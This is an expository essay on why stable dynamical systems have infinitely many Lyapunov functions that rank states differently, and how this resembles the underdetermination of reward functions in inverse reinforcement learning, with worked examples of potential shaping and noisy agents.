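# Non-uniqueness of Lyapunov functions and the identifiability of a system's implicit objective

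## Stable systems, Lyapunov functions and the idea of an implicit objective

A Lyapunov function is a quantity, computed from the state of a system, that is lowest where the system comes to rest and falls along every path that leads there. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced such functions in 1892 as a way to prove that systems are stable. Because the function falls towards its minimum, an observer can also describe the system as minimising it and call it the system's objective. The objective is implicit because nothing inside the system needs to represent it. But every stable system has infinitely many Lyapunov functions, and they do not all rank states the same way. Whether any of them deserves to be called the objective is therefore partly a question of identifiability, meaning how much an observer can infer from a system's complete behaviour about something that nobody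 observes directly.

### A system that settles

A dynamical system consists of a set of states and a fixed rule for how the state changes over time. The rule and the present state together determine the whole future. An orbit, or trajectory, is the path the system follows through its states from a given start.

Take a system whose state is a pair of numbers, x and y, with the rule

x' = −x + 4y
y' = −2y

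where the prime stands for the rate of change per unit of time. The number y shrinks at twice its own size. Left alone, x would shrink too, but a positive y drives it upwards. The equations are simple enough to solve. From a start (x₀, y₀),

y(t) = y₀e^(−2t)
x(t) = (x₀ + 4y₀)e^(−t) − 4y₀e^(−2t)

Starting from (0, 1), the solution is x = 4(e^(−t) − e^(−2t)) and y = e^(−2t). So x rises from 0 to a maximum of 1 at t = ln 2 (about 0.69), when y has fallen to ¼. After that, both decrease towards zero.

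An equilibrium is a state at which every rate of change is zero. Here y' = 0 forces y = 0, and then x' = 0 forces x = 0, so (0, 0) is the only equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable if orbits that start near it stay near it, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. The lowest point of a frictionless pendulum is stable but not asymptotically stable, because after a small push the pendulum keeps swinging near that point without settling there. In what follows, a "stable system" is one whose equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

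An attractor is a state or set of states to which a system converges. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, found no agreement on the most useful definition, though the differences hardly matter for a single resting point. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting states from which the system converges to it. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *basin of attraction* compares it to a drainage basin, where all the surface water runs to the lowest point. In the example system, both exponentials decay to zero over time from any starting state, so the basin of (0, 0) is the whole plane.

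### Lyapunov functions and what they prove

Put the equilibrium at the origin. A function V of the state is a Lyapunov function if it is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else in the basin, and if it strictly falls along every orbit except the one that sits at the origin. When V is smooth, the chain rule gives its rate of change:

V' = (∂V/∂x)·x' + (∂V/∂y)·y'

The right-hand side contains only V and the rule of the system. According to Hafstein (2026), in *Lyapunov Functions and Their Computation by Linear Optimization*, the whole theory is useful because one can check that V falls without solving for the orbits, which is very difficult or impossible for most systems.

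Squared distance from the resting point, x² + y², is the obvious first guess for the example system. It fails. The function x² + 4y², which counts y more heavily, works. Along the orbit from (0, 1) the two behave like this:

| Time | x | y | x² + y² | x² + 4y² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 2.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 1.05 | 1.45 |
| 0.69 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
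| 1 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The distance drops, rises above its starting value and drops again, so anyone who took "getting closer to the origin" as the system's objective would have to say that it spends part of its time doing worse. For V = x² + 4y² the chain rule gives

V' = 2x(−x + 4y) + 8y(−2y) = −2[(x − 2y)² + 4y²]

which is negative everywhere except at the origin. One orbit in a table could never establish that. The formula covers all of them.

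Lyapunov's theorem uses the falling quantity V to prove stability. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) reproduces the two original statements. If a suitable V never rises along an orbit, the equilibrium is stable. If V strictly falls, nearby orbits also converge to the equilibrium. This result extends to the whole plane if V also grows without limit in every direction, which prevents orbits from escaping to infinity while V keeps falling.

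In this example, V can only fall, so an orbit that starts inside the ellipse x² + 4y² = c can never leave it. Hafstein describes such regions as traps for the dynamics. V also lies between one and four times the squared distance from the origin, so the system never gets further away than twice its starting distance, which proves the "stays near" half. For convergence, a little algebra shows that V always falls at a rate of at least 0.76 times its own value. It therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−0.76t), and the state converges to the origin.

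Finding a suitable V can be very hard, which raises the question of whether one always exists. In 1949, José Luis Massera proved that an asymptotically stable equilibrium always has a Lyapunov function if the rule is smooth and does not vary with time. Kurzweil (1956), in *On the inversion of Ljapunov's second theorem on stability of motion*, and Massera, almost simultaneously, showed that an infinitely differentiable one exists even if the rule is only continuous. These results do not cover equilibria that are stable but not attracting. Kellett notes that some of these have no suitable function of the state alone, even if the function is only required not to increase.

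The converse theorems guarantee that every stable system lowers some quantity, so there is always something that can be read as its objective. For the same reason, saying that a stable system lowers some quantity adds no information about it. A description of its objective is informative only if it specifies which quantity the system lowers.

### Why a Lyapunov function looks like an objective

People are tempted to read a Lyapunov function as an objective largely because of gradient descent, the standard method for minimising a function by computer. The function's gradient at a point gives the direction of steepest increase, so the method repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction.

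Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, works through a program that finds the square root of two like this. The objective is (z² − 2)², which is zero when z is √2. Its slope is 4z(z² − 2). Starting from an estimate of 1, where the slope is −4, and with a step size of 0.001, the first step moves the estimate to 1.004, and the later ones carry it on towards 1.41421. Flint points out that somebody could overwrite the estimate with another number in the middle of the run and the program would still arrive. (He is a little generous about which numbers. A small negative one leads to −√2, and with this step size anything above about 22.4 overshoots by more at every step and never comes back.)

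Now let the steps become so small that they merge into continuous motion. The system then follows the rule z' = −∇U(z), where U is the objective and ∇U its gradient, and the chain rule gives

U' = −|∇U|²

The objective falls everywhere except where the gradient is zero. So, as Hafstein observes, a function that a system descends in this way is a natural Lyapunov function for it near any strict minimum that is also an isolated resting point. Hafstein calls the Lyapunov function a mathematical extension of energy, in the sense that a pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs still. In *Lyapunov Functions*, Polyak and Shcherbakov (2017) start by observing that minimising a function and establishing asymptotic stability have much in common, and use this to estimate how fast stable systems converge.

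The argument so far goes from a known objective to a Lyapunov function. Reading a Lyapunov function as an objective requires the converse, which does not follow without further argument. Even in the square-root program, the distance |z − √2| also falls at every step from any positive estimate below about 15.8, so the decrease alone does not identify (z² − 2)² as the objective. Flint introduces that formula as one function a programmer could use. The formula does appear in the code, but this does not identify it as the objective either, because the program uses only its slope. The program calculates the formula's value on every pass without using it, so deleting that line would leave the estimates exactly the same.

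The example system lowers x² + 4y², but it does not follow the steepest descent of that function or any other, at least when distance on the plane is measured in the usual way. If it followed the steepest descent of some function U, the rate at which x' changes with y would equal the rate at which y' changes with x, since both would be the same mixed second derivative of −U, but the first rate is 4 and the second is 0.

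### What a function adds to a target

One can call a system an optimiser without naming a function. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, even when disturbed along the way. Examples include a ball in a valley, a tree that keeps growing after somebody cuts off a branch, and a sealed building site containing workers, materials and a blueprint. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A capped bottle of water does not qualify either, because the set of states the water stays in is no smaller than the set it could have started from.

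Flint acknowledges that this is very close to the idea of a dynamical system with one or more attractors. In a review below Flint's post, a reviewer goes further and calls the clause about disturbances redundant, since a push that leaves the system inside its basin of attraction cannot change where it ends up. The reviewer also objects that a target set only separates states inside it from states outside it, whereas in studying agents it is more natural to grade states on a continuous scale with a utility function.

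A Lyapunov function would grade the states, which commits whoever uses it to much more than Flint's description does. In Flint's terms, the example system has only a target, (0, 0), and a basin, the whole plane. If we call x² + 4y² its objective, every state also gets a rank. The state (0, 1) scores 4 and (1, ¼) scores 1.25, so the second is better. The system's behaviour supports that ranking, since the orbit from the first state passes through the second and never returns. But (1, 0) and (0, ½) both score 1, which makes them equally good, and the behaviour gives no evidence for or against that because no orbit leads from either state to the other. From (1, 0) the system moves straight along the x axis to the origin, while from (0, ½) it follows a curve above the axis and reaches the axis only in the limit.

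Some researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents and goals are, build the ranking into their definition. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a set of working definitions from a research group in that field, defines an optimizing system as one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of its states. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Altair states that the ordering is an input to the definition, that it is not unique, and that nobody inside the system needs to hold it as a preference. He also insists that it must rank states for what they are and not for where they lead. Every state in a basin leads to the same place, so a ranking by destination would make them all tie. Altair does think that in virtually all practical cases the system is more or less objectively optimising for one criterion, but he leaves the argument for a later post.

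An ordering still contains less information than a numerical function. According to *Order-theoretic optimization*, an ordering is enough to tell whether a trajectory is going up, but comparing how strongly two trajectories optimise typically requires more, such as a probability measure or a utility function. So the claim that a system has an objective can have at least three strengths. It can mean that there is a target, that there is a ranking of all the states, or that there is a scale on which the gaps between states are meaningful. A Lyapunov function supplies all three, even when the evidence doesn't support all of them.

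*Defining optimization* reports that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. It lists simple attractors, where a system merely settles, among the awkward cases, because most people use the word for something surprising or impressive. It nevertheless accepts them as optimizers, though dull ones. These dull cases are useful here because nothing about the behaviour of a system of two equations is hidden, so if the objective is still unsettled, missing data cannot be the reason.

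### Identifiability and the question

Statisticians and economists say that a quantity is not identifiable when the data cannot determine it, however much of the same data they collect. Suppose a café sells a coffee and a roll together for 5 euros and never sells either alone. A customer could not work out the price of the coffee even from a thousand receipts, because 3 euros for the coffee and 2 for the roll fit them as well as 4 and 1. Only the sum of the two prices is identifiable from the receipts.

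The test in *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) is roughly whether we would know the quantity we want if we knew everything about the population that the data come from. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) makes this exact using a collection of possible situations, a map from each situation to what one observes, and a map from each situation to what one wants to learn. The quantity is identifiable at a particular observation if it has the same value in every situation that produces that observation. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the term "identifiability" in 1949, wanted to separate non-identifiability from the ordinary problem of having too little data, because even infinitely many observations would not make the quantity identifiable.

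Even when the data don't identify a quantity, they may identify some feature of it. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, define a feature of the unknown as identifiable if all the alternatives that fit the data equally well share it, as all the possible price lists in the café share the sum. Often the data determine a function up to a class, meaning that they determine it except for a stated set of changes that would leave the data the same. Lewbel's example is a consumer's utility. Under standard conditions, what people would buy at each price and income reveals which bundles of goods they rank equally and which they rank higher, but not how much utility they get from any of them. Stretching or squeezing the utility scale in any way that preserves the order leaves the purchases the same.

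For a stable system, each situation pairs a rule with a Lyapunov function that fits it. We observe the rule itself, and with it the orbit from every starting state, and we want to identify the function. The function is not identifiable, because each rule has infinitely many Lyapunov functions. These can order the states differently, whereas the consumer's possible utility functions all give the same order. It is therefore unclear which Lyapunov function, if any, should be called the system's objective. Researchers who infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour face a related ambiguity.

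The most cautious answer is to keep only what all the Lyapunov functions share and treat everything else as an artefact of description. Those who want a single function can look for a rule that picks one out. A mathematical construction may supply it, for instance by penalising every moment spent away from rest and summing the penalties over time. Another option is to look at the mechanism and ask which function the system is descending. However, *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* recalls that any ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function counts as steepest descent under a suitable metric, that is, a way of measuring lengths and angles, so the mechanism would have to fix the metric as well. Finally, one can choose the simplest function that fits, the one with the shortest description.

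## How many Lyapunov functions one stable system has

There is nothing special about the 4 in x² + 4y². Take the example system again, x' = −x + 4y and y' = −2y, and try V = x² + ky² for any number k. The chain rule gives

V' = 2x(−x + 4y) + 2ky(−2y) = −2[(x − 2y)² + (2k − 4)y²]

which is negative everywhere except at the origin exactly when k exceeds 2. Squared distance is the case k = 1, which is why it failed. (The case k = 2 is a borderline one. An orbit that crosses the line x = 2y stops descending for an instant and then carries on, so the value still falls over any stretch of time. The standard theorems require a strictly negative rate, which rules it out.)

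So the system has a Lyapunov function for every k above 2, and these functions can rank the same states differently. With k = 3, the states (3, 0) and (0, 1.5) have values 9 and 6.75, so (3, 0) is worse. With k = 10, the values are 9 and 22.5, so (3, 0) is better. With k = 4, they tie. All of these functions prove stability equally well, and because no orbit connects the two states, the dynamics don't determine which is better.

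The number k sets the weight of y² relative to x². If we measure y in different units and write Y = √k·y, then x² + ky² becomes x² + Y², the ordinary squared distance. Distance from rest therefore always falls if y is measured in suitable units. *Linear quadratic Lyapunov theory* (2019), a set of lecture slides, gives the general result for linear systems: a stable one may approach its resting state unevenly, but a change of coordinates can always make the approach steady. The example has many such changes of coordinates, and they rank states differently.

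### Rescaling and adding

One kind of freedom is harmless. Let φ be an increasing function with φ(0) = 0 and a positive slope at every positive number. If V is a Lyapunov function, then so is φ(V), because

φ(V)' = φ'(V)·V'

and a positive number times a negative one is negative. (Here φ' is the slope of φ.) From x² + 4y² we get its square, its square root, and 1 − e^(−(x² + 4y²)), which never reaches 1. Kellett describes a method of Vladimir Zubov's that produces functions of this last sort. They climb towards 1 at the edge of the basin, and the rescaling −log(1 − s) turns them into functions that grow without limit there.

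Rescaling a Lyapunov function changes the gaps between states' values but not their order. The states (0, 1) and (1, ¼) have values 4 and 1.25 under x² + 4y², 16 and 1.56 under its square, and 0.98 and 0.71 under the bounded version. Conversely, if two Lyapunov functions put all states in the same order, each is a rescaling of the other, because each value of one corresponds to exactly one value of the other. If a stable system's Lyapunov functions differed only by rescaling, the system would be like Lewbel's consumer, whose purchases reveal an order of preference without a scale, and we could reasonably call that order the system's objective.

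But Lyapunov functions also add. If V and W both fall along every orbit, then so does aV + bW for any positive a and b, since its rate of change is aV' + bW'. Mathematicians call a set with this property a convex cone. Adding V to a rescaling of itself produces nothing new, but adding functions that disagree does change the order. Give x² + 3y² the weight 1 − s and x² + 10y² the weight s, and the mixture is

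x² + (3 + 7s)y²

As s grows from 0 to 1, the ranking of (3, 0) and (0, 1.5) reverses at s = 1/7. Whenever two Lyapunov functions rank two states in opposite orders, some mixture of the functions gives both states the same value. The product of two Lyapunov functions V and W is also a Lyapunov function, because (VW)' = V'W + VW', and both terms are negative away from rest.

Moulay (2010), in *Some properties of Lyapunov function sets*, studies the geometry and topology of the set of all Lyapunov functions of a system. *On continuation and convex Lyapunov functions* (2023) gives stable systems that have no convex Lyapunov function, meaning one that is bowl-shaped with no dents, but each system's Lyapunov functions still form a convex cone. *The geometry of convex cones associated with the Lyapunov inequality* (2005) studies the cones of quadratic Lyapunov functions, in connection with the problem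 of finding one Lyapunov function for several systems. For example, x² + 4y² also falls along every orbit of x' = −x, y' = −y, whose orbits move straight towards the origin, so the function does not determine the system either.

### The Lyapunov equation

For linear systems there is a recipe that produces every quadratic Lyapunov function. Write the state as a column z of n numbers and the rule as z' = Az, where A is a matrix. In the example, A has the rows (−1, 4) and (0, −2). Any quadratic function has the form V = zᵀPz, where P is a symmetric matrix and the superscript T stands for the transpose, and the product rule gives

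V' = zᵀ(AᵀP + PA)z

To make V fall at the rate zᵀQz, one has to solve

AᵀP + PA = −Q

for P. This is the Lyapunov equation. A symmetric matrix Q is positive definite if zᵀQz is positive for every z except zero. As Kellett recounts, Lyapunov's original monograph already contained the main result, which is that if the origin is asymptotically stable, every positive definite Q yields a positive definite P. The slides add that this P is the only solution. Anyone may therefore write down a rate of fall first, as any positive definite quadratic, and obtain the one quadratic function that falls at that rate.

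In two dimensions the equation is short enough to solve by hand. Let V = ax² + 2bxy + cy² and let the desired rate of fall be q₁x² + 2q₂xy + q₃y². Matching the terms gives

a = q₁/2
b = (2q₁ + q₂)/3
c = 2b + q₃/4

If we require V to fall at the rate 6x² + 4y², for instance, we get V = 3x² + 8xy + 9y². This function equals 20 at (1, 1) and 4 at (1, −1), whereas every function in the family x² + ky² has the same value at both states. The function x² − 2xy + 5y², which falls at the rate 2x² − 14xy + 28y², reverses the order, with values of 4 at (1, 1) and 8 at (1, −1).

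A symmetric matrix of size n has n(n + 1)/2 independent entries, so a linear system with n variables has a family of quadratic Lyapunov functions with that many adjustable numbers. That is 3 for the example, 55 for ten variables, and 5,050 for a hundred. One of these numbers only sets the function's overall scale, which doesn't affect how it ranks states. The others all affect the ranking, because two such quadratics that are not multiples of each other always rank some pair of states differently.

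The recipe is reliable only when it starts from Q. An arbitrary positive definite P may give a Q that is not positive definite, as squared distance does in the example.

Nonlinear systems can also have many Lyapunov functions. If a nonlinear system has a stable linear approximation at its resting state, the quadratic Lyapunov functions for the approximation also work for the system itself sufficiently close to rest. *Linear quadratic Lyapunov theory* proves stability this way with Q equal to the identity matrix, then remarks that the choice was arbitrary and that others can give better estimates. Because a stability proof needs only one such function, the arbitrary choice is a problem only when someone wants to interpret the chosen function as the system's objective.

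### One orbit at a time

Quadratic functions make up a tiny part of a stable system's Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function has to fall along each orbit, which restricts how its values on the same orbit relate to each other. From one orbit to the next, the values only have to vary smoothly.

Every orbit except the resting one crosses the ellipse x² + 4y² = 1 exactly once, because x² + 4y² falls to zero as time runs forwards and grows without limit as time runs backwards. Every state except the origin can therefore be labelled by the point where its orbit crosses the ellipse and the time since the crossing, which is negative if the crossing is still to come. As the system moves, the crossing point stays the same and the time increases. A Lyapunov function is any function that strictly decreases as this time increases, varies smoothly from one crossing point to the next, and shrinks to zero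 as the state approaches the origin.

It follows that two states on different orbits can come out in either order. Let p and q be the two states, neither of them at rest, and let V be x² + 4y². Give every point on the ellipse a positive weight g that varies smoothly around it, and define

W(z) = g(the point where the orbit of z crosses the ellipse) · V(z)

The weight is constant along each orbit, so W is a positive multiple of V there and falls whenever V does. The weight has a maximum and a minimum, both positive, so W goes to zero at the origin and nowhere else. Set the weight to 1 except on a short stretch around the crossing point of p that excludes the crossing point of q, and let the weight at the crossing point of p be M. Then W(p) = M·V(p) and W(q) = V(q), so p ranks as worse than q under W if M is greater than V(q)/V(p), and as better if M is smaller.

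The same argument works for any stable system with a smooth rule, using a low enough level set of any smooth Lyapunov function in place of the ellipse. It also works for more than two states. Ten states on ten different orbits can be ranked in any of their 3,628,800 possible orders, because each has its own weight. Every choice still ranks the states along a single orbit in the same order, with the resting state below them all.

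Orbits with different weights all converge to the origin, so W may have a kink there even if it is smooth everywhere else. Kvalheim (2025), in *Differential topology of the spaces of asymptotically stable vector fields*, smooths such functions at their minimum by composing them with an increasing function that is sufficiently flat at zero. This only rescales W, so it preserves the ranking.

The example even has reversals that one can write down as polynomials. Let u = x + 4y. Then u' = −x + 4y − 8y = −u, so u shrinks at its own size while y shrinks at twice its own size. It follows that u⁴, u²y and y² all shrink at four times their own size, and so does any combination

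L = u⁴ + n·u²y + m·y²

If n² is less than 4m, L is positive away from the origin and satisfies L' = −4L everywhere. With n = 0 and m = 1, L is 81 at (3, 0) and 1,298.25 at (0, 1.5). With n = −47 and m = 576, L is still 81 at (3, 0) but 54 at (0, 1.5). These two functions decrease at the same percentage rate in every state, yet they rank the two states in opposite orders.

The logarithm of L falls at a constant rate of 4. Giesl, Hamzi and colleagues (2016) include functions like this as one of two types in *Approximation of Lyapunov Functions from Noisy Data*. They state that if orbits approach a resting state exponentially fast, then for any chosen constant rate there is a function T that falls at that rate everywhere else in the basin. T goes to minus infinity at the resting state, so one has to take its exponential to get a Lyapunov function in the usual sense. The rate alone does not determine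 T, because one also has to choose its values on a surface that every orbit crosses, such as the ellipse here, and these values can be any smooth function.

The researchers want to find a Lyapunov function for an unknown system from noisy measurements of how it moves. Their algorithm first estimates the rule governing the motion, then computes a function with a specified rate of fall. As the data become denser, the error bounds shrink and the computed function gets closer to the Lyapunov function with that rate, but no amount of data would determine which rate to specify.

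Timing the orbits also doesn't help an observer narrow down the set of Lyapunov functions, because the paths and their direction already determine it. Suppose a second system follows the same paths in the same direction, but faster in some places and slower in others. At each state, the rate at which V falls is multiplied by a positive number, so the second system has exactly the same Lyapunov functions as the first. *Lyapounov Functions of closed Cone Fields* (2015) uses a framework that specifies the directions in which a system may move and ignores its speed. (Its functions rise along orbits instead of falling, a sign convention it describes as non-standard.)

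Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr (2021), in *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative*, use changes of speed to prove a much more general result for systems that may have several attractors or cycles. A complete Lyapunov function decreases strictly along every orbit outside the chain-recurrent set, which is roughly the set of states to which the system returns, or would return if given arbitrarily small nudges. On any closed and bounded region outside that set, any sufficiently smooth negative function is the rate of change of some complete Lyapunov function along the system's orbits.

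The proof begins by speeding the system up or slowing it down at each state so that the prescribed rate becomes a constant −1. It then covers the region with finitely many "flow boxes", each a tube of neighbouring orbits, and multiplies an existing Lyapunov function by a large constant to make it very steep. Inside each tube, the proof gives the function a slope of exactly −1 in the middle and blends it back into the old function near the walls. The extra steepness keeps the function from rising along any orbit where the two are blended. Several numerical methods already fixed the rate in advance and solved for the function, but before this theorem they had no guarantee that such a function existed.

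### Running costs

One can also describe all this freedom in economic terms. Suppose that being in state z costs r(z) per unit of time, where r is zero at rest and positive elsewhere. Call r a running cost. Starting from z, the system follows its orbit z(t) and runs up a total of

V(z) = ∫₀^∞ r(z(t)) dt

If the total V is finite and varies smoothly with the starting state, it is a Lyapunov function. As the system moves, the part already accumulated drops out of V, so V' = −r.

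The reverse also works. Take any smooth Lyapunov function V and define the running cost as its own rate of fall, r = −V'. Between time 0 and time T, the system runs up

∫₀^T r(z(t)) dt = V(z(0)) − V(z(T))

As T grows, the state approaches rest and V(z(T)) goes to zero, so the total cost is V(z(0)). Every smooth Lyapunov function is therefore the total future cost for one running cost, and different functions have different running costs. Control engineers call this total the cost-to-go. For a quadratic running cost zᵀQz, it equals zᵀPz, where P solves the Lyapunov equation, so they can compute the total cost of an infinitely long orbit without simulating it.

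The running cost for x² + ky² is 2x² − 8xy + 4ky². From (3, 0) the system moves along the x axis with x = 3e^(−t), and the total is 9 for every k. From (0, 1.5) it follows x = 6(e^(−t) − e^(−2t)) and y = 1.5e^(−2t). The x² term then contributes 6 to the total and the xy term −6, so they cancel and leave the y² term's 2.25k, which is 6.75 for k = 3 and 22.5 for k = 10. The two functions therefore rank the starting points differently because they weight y² differently. A state with a higher running cost can also have a lower total. With k = 3, the running cost is 27 at (0, 1.5) and 18 at (3, 0), but the total is lower from (0, 1.5) because y decays so fast.

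The two simpler freedoms also change the running cost. Adding Lyapunov functions adds their running costs. Rescaling V to φ(V) multiplies the running cost by φ'(V), so the running cost for V² is 2V times that for V. Squaring therefore gives disproportionately more weight to states far from the equilibrium, but it leaves the ordering of states by Lyapunov value unchanged.

Some running costs don't produce a Lyapunov function because their total over time is infinite. For example, the system x' = −x³ settles at zero so slowly that x² shrinks only like 1/(2t), so the integral of x² over time is infinite. The integral of x⁴ is finite and equals x²/2, where x is the starting state, and this is a Lyapunov function. Massera's 1949 converse theorem uses an integral of this kind, with a running cost that depends only on the distance from rest. Much of the skill lies in choosing a running cost that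 shrinks quickly enough near the resting state. Kellett notes that most later proofs use similar constructions.

The difficulty disappears if orbits approach the equilibrium exponentially fast. The other type of function in the paper by Giesl, Hamzi and colleagues covers that case. Each smooth running cost that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere and does not approach zero far away gives a Lyapunov function on the whole basin, unique up to an added constant. The example system meets the exponential condition, so x² + y², x² + 100y² and x² + y² + x⁴ are all admissible running costs for it.

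Choosing a Lyapunov function therefore means choosing a penalty per moment spent in each state, and these penalties do not affect the system's motion. With the sign reversed, they are very close to what researchers who study agents call a reward function.

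## How reward functions are underdetermined by behaviour, and how the two ambiguities compare

Control engineers choose a running cost and calculate the total cost, whereas researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of an optimal controller can recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost it minimises. Usually this is impossible, because many rewards produce the same behaviour. Researchers have since worked out exactly which rewards do, so we can compare this ambiguity with that of Lyapunov functions in some detail.

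### An agent with two states

A Markov decision process models an agent that makes a sequence of choices. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each possible next state that depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps from now by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random.

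The value of a state is the discounted total that the agent can expect when it starts there. Under the best policy, the value function V satisfies Bellman's equation:

V(s) = the largest, over all actions a, of Q(s, a)
Q(s, a) = expected value of [R(s, a, s') + γV(s')]

Here s' is the next state, and Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the equation has only one solution. Applying the right-hand side to two different guesses for V shrinks the gap between them to at most γ times its size. Since a solution is left unchanged by this step, the gap between any two solutions must be zero.

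Suppose there are two states, A and B, and in each the agent can stay or move to the other. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let the reward be 1 for staying in A and 0 for everything else. The best policy is to stay in A and to leave B. Under this policy, A is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and B is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 because the agent reaches A one step later. Leaving A or staying in B for one step, then returning to the best policy, is worth only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

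### Zero reward

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips in Google Maps data, using a function with 360 million parameters.

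Ng and Russell characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy then receives the same total reward and is therefore optimal. The same is true of any constant reward.

Ruling out constant rewards doesn't help much, because a reward of 1 for each step on which the agent does what it was seen to do, and 0 otherwise, always explains its behaviour. Cao and colleagues let this reward vary freely from state to state, but then the observed behaviour may not be optimal. If the agent was seen to stay in A and leave B, and these actions are rewarded with 1 and 100, it does best to shuttle between the two instead of staying in A. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a more everyday example, in which an agent that moves from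 one place to another may like the second place or dislike the first.

Ng and Russell's method chooses among the compatible rewards by favouring one under which the observed policy outperforms the next-best alternative by as much as possible. This rule doesn't come from the behaviour itself. Shehab and colleagues report that there is generally no consensus on how to choose.

### Potential shaping

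In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a large family of changes to a reward that never affect the best policy. Their interest was practical, since designers often add hints to a reward to make an agent learn faster and don't want the hints to change what it learns. Pick any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and replace R with

R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. In the two-state example, let Φ be 0 in A and 10 in B:

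| Step | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = +9 | 9 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |
| B to B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |

The best policy is still to stay in A and to leave B, even though the new reward seems to favour going to B. Leaving A earns nine times as much as staying there, and leaving B loses 10. A round trip from A earns an extra 9 on the way out and loses 10 on the way back, but the discount reduces that loss to 9, so the agent gains nothing from the detour.

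When we add up the discounted changes along any path, the +γΦ(s') from each step cancels the discounted −Φ(s') from the next, leaving only −Φ at the starting state. Every policy's total from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the comparison between policies doesn't change. This holds in any environment because the argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

Shaping does change the values of the states, to 10 for A and 9 − 10 = −1 for B. With a potential of −10 in B, the values would be 10 for A and 19 for B, so B would be the better state. The agent would still leave B at once, because the reward for leaving would be 10. The agent's behaviour therefore doesn't determine which state has the higher value, just as the orbits of a stable system don't determine whether (3, 0) is better than (0, 1.5).

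### What optimal and noisy agents reveal

Shaping is not the only freedom. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, found the exact class of compatible rewards for several kinds of agent. They begin with an optimal agent whose best actions the observer knows in every state. A reward fits such an agent if and only if there is some function Ψ of the state such that

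expected value of [R(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is one of the best. Ψ plays the part of the value function. In the two-state example, the condition becomes

reward for staying in A = 0.1Ψ(A)
reward for leaving B = Ψ(B) − 0.9Ψ(A)
reward for leaving A < Ψ(A) − 0.9Ψ(B)
reward for staying in B < 0.1Ψ(B)

With Ψ(A) = 10 and Ψ(B) = 9, the first two rewards are 1 and 0, as in the original. But the reward for leaving A can be any number below 1.9, and the reward for staying in B can be any number below 0.9. A penalty of a million for leaving A would not change the behaviour, because the agent never leaves A.

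If two rewards satisfy these conditions, so does their sum (add the two Ψs), and so does any positive multiple of either. The rewards that fit an optimal agent therefore form a convex cone, as the Lyapunov functions of a stable system do. Zero reward is the tip of this cone, and the strict inequalities exclude it only because the observer knows that leaving A is a mistake. An observer who knows only that the agent's actions are optimal, not that the others are worse, has to replace "<" with "≤", which admits zero reward.

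An agent that makes mistakes reveals more, as long as the mistakes follow a known pattern. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)), where β says how reliably it picks the better action. In A, the two actions have Q-values of 10 and 8.1, and in B they have 9 and 8.1. If β is 1, the agent stays in A 87% of the time and leaves B 71% of the time. Doubling every reward would raise these figures to 98% and 86%, though it would not affect an optimal agent at all. (The observer has to know β. Halving it at the same time would bring back the original figures.)

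Shaping still has no effect, because it lowers all the Q-values in a state by the same Φ(s) and so leaves the differences between them unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove that the policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent determines the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the average. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 4 in both cases is equivalent to a reward of 8 in one and 0 in the other. Redistribution also allows any reward for transitions that cannot happen. This second ambiguity disappears if the reward may depend only on the state and the action, which the rest of this section assumes.

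### Any function of the state can be the value function

Another model of a noisy agent leads to an explicit formula. The agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for varied choices, equal to λ times the entropy of its choice. The entropy is zero if the agent always does the same thing and largest if all actions are equally likely. According to Skalse and colleagues, this agent's policy leaves the same freedom in choosing the reward function as a Boltzmann-rational agent's policy does.

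Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of the state. Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward makes π the best policy for this agent and v its value function:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · (expected value of v(s'))

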